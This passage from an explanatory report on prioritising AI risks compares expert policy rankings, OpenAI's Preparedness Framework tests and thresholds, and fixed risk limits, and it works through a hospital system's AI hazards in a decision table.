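The experts considered the desirability and feasibility of most categories uncertain, and by the end they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, so the researchers suggest that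 decision-makers focus on measures that don't need the federal government. Legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems is one way to make such measures work better.

This ranking is closer to a decision than a list of dangers is, but "promising" combines how well a measure would work with how likely it is to be adopted. Suppose mandatory audits would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 20% and have a 10% chance of becoming law, while a voluntary standard would cut it by 2% and has a 90% chance of adoption. Their expected effects are almost equal, at 2% and 1.8%. But the audits would be worth campaigning for, while the standard would probably be adopted anyway.

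Feasibility also depends on who is reading the ranking. A charity has to take the chance of a federal law as given, but a senator does not, because the senator's own vote affects that chance. An expert forecast that Congress will reject mandatory audits would be self-fulfilling if members voted against the audits because of it.

These answers, like the MIT panel's, came before the Hugging Face break-in, which may have changed what is politically feasible more than what works.

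### OpenAI's tests for which dangers to track

OpenAI takes a different approach and decides which dangers deserve advance preparation by applying fixed tests. Its Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company explains that it tracks a capability if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is a believable route from the capability to severe harm.
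- **Measurable:** tests can show how close a model is to having the capability.
- **Severe:** the harm would be very large.
- **Net new:** people could not already do the same damage without advanced AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody could undo it.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was coming, but version 2 appears to be the latest published version as of early December 2026.

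OpenAI's list is much shorter than ECRI's because a danger has to pass all five tests to get on it, whereas any one of several factors can put a hazard on ECRI's. Of the health system's four hazards, only the attack might pass. Outages are not severe enough, biased decisions existed long before AI, and wrong advice harms patients one at a time. Such a short list makes sense for a company deciding which capabilities to test before it releases a model, but a hospital that used the same five tests would ignore $24 million of its $36 million in expected losses.

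The requirement that a risk be measurable is the hardest to defend, because a danger can be just as large when no test for it exists. OpenAI partly addresses this by keeping a second group, Research Categories, for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria.

Persuasion, which the first version tracked, is now in neither group. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole, but argues that OpenAI should still watch for it. The critique has a point, because AI that slowly changes what millions of people believe could do enormous harm that isn't instantaneous and might be reversible only in theory.

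OpenAI has since had to consider the subject again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document about its legal duties that covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company therefore keeps two lists of AI dangers, which is reasonable because it uses one to decide when to hold back a model and the other to show regulators that it is meeting its obligations.

### Separate lists and fixed limits

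A joint list is useful only if somebody can move money or staff between its rows. The state agencies that Jones studied could compare air pollution with hazardous waste, but they could not transfer the waste budget to the air office. If the health system's insurer pays for network security and a research grant pays for work on bias, ranking the two together achieves little, and separate lists would be quicker to make. Separate lists also suit hazards with very different time horizons, because a manager choosing next month's repairs gains nothing from a row about the next 30 years.

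Some hazards need a limit instead of a rank. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, generally treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable whatever the benefits. It treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, employers have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

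OpenAI's policy also requires adequate safeguards before release if a model reaches the "High" level in a tracked category. At the "Critical" level, it requires them during development too. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

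The limit had consequences even before that announcement. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI paused some of its training of advanced models after finding that Astra might have crossed the threshold. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The pause and the monitoring are clearer evidence of a changed decision than anything in the record of environmental rankings, although the Hugging Face break-in happened at about the same time and probably contributed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the Astra finding and the break-in as reasons for concern.

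The main advantage of a limit is that it works without a common scale. OpenAI paused the training without having to decide whether a cyberattack is worse than biased hiring. The main weakness is that whoever sets a limit can usually move it. OpenAI began to rewrite its policy in the same month that a model approached the highest threshold. The changes it announced add safeguards, but a company under more commercial pressure could use the same freedom to remove them.

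Limits also work best for activities that an organisation can stop. OpenAI can pause training, and the health system can switch off its chatbot or screening tool, but the health system can't stop criminals from attacking it. If its managers' limit is a 0.5% chance per year of losing $100 million, the attack exceeds it at 1%. Spending their whole $3 million budget on making attacks rarer would lower the chance only to 0.9%, which is still over the limit. They would do better to tell the board that the risk exceeds the limit, since the board can buy insurance or find a larger sum, and to spend the $3 million where it would do more good.

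### What a useful list should state

A list should begin by stating the decision it will inform. The table below is for the health system's management team, which has $3 million to spend next year, and it counts losses to patients as well as to the hospitals.

| Hazard | Expected loss per year (plausible range) | Decision | Who has to act | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased screening tool | $8 million ($8–16 million) | Fund | The tool's developer | A loss below $6,250 per victim |
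| Outage of an AI service | $6 million ($3–12 million) | Fund | The IT department | Losses below $2 million a year |
| Wrong advice from a chatbot | $10 million ($5–15 million) | Look for a better programme | The chatbot's supplier and the nurses | A programme that removes over 40% of the loss |
| AI-assisted attack on the network | $12 million ($1.2–120 million) | Study the frequency | The security team | More than one attack every 17 years |

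The largest risk is in the last row, and a reader can see why.

The magnitudes don't have to be precise to be useful. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) recommends simple quantitative models combined with managers' own judgment over rankings based on words such as "high" and "low". Managers can calculate what a programme is worth if each row has a figure, but not if three rows out of four are just rated "high".

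The time horizon matters most when some remedies last longer than others. Suppose the $3 million for the attack bought network equipment that worked for ten years, while the other programmes needed new money every year. The equipment would avert $12 million over the decade, so the managers should buy it in the first year and turn to bias and outages in the second.

The column on who has to act is easy to leave out. Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility for a risk into capability (who can address it), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act lets the harm happen). For the biased tool, the health system has the obligation to its patients, but only the developer can retrain the model. If the developer refuses, the health system can't get the 40% reduction at any price, and its managers have to choose between checking the results by hand and withdrawing the tool.

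The last column is useful only if someone can tell when its conditions are met. Managers can't observe a rate of one attack every 17 years within a single health system, but across 1,000 similar systems that rate would mean about 60 attacks a year, compared with the ten that the current estimate implies. The managers could write the figure of 60 into the list in January, name someone to count the reports, and agree to reopen the decision if the count comes close to it.
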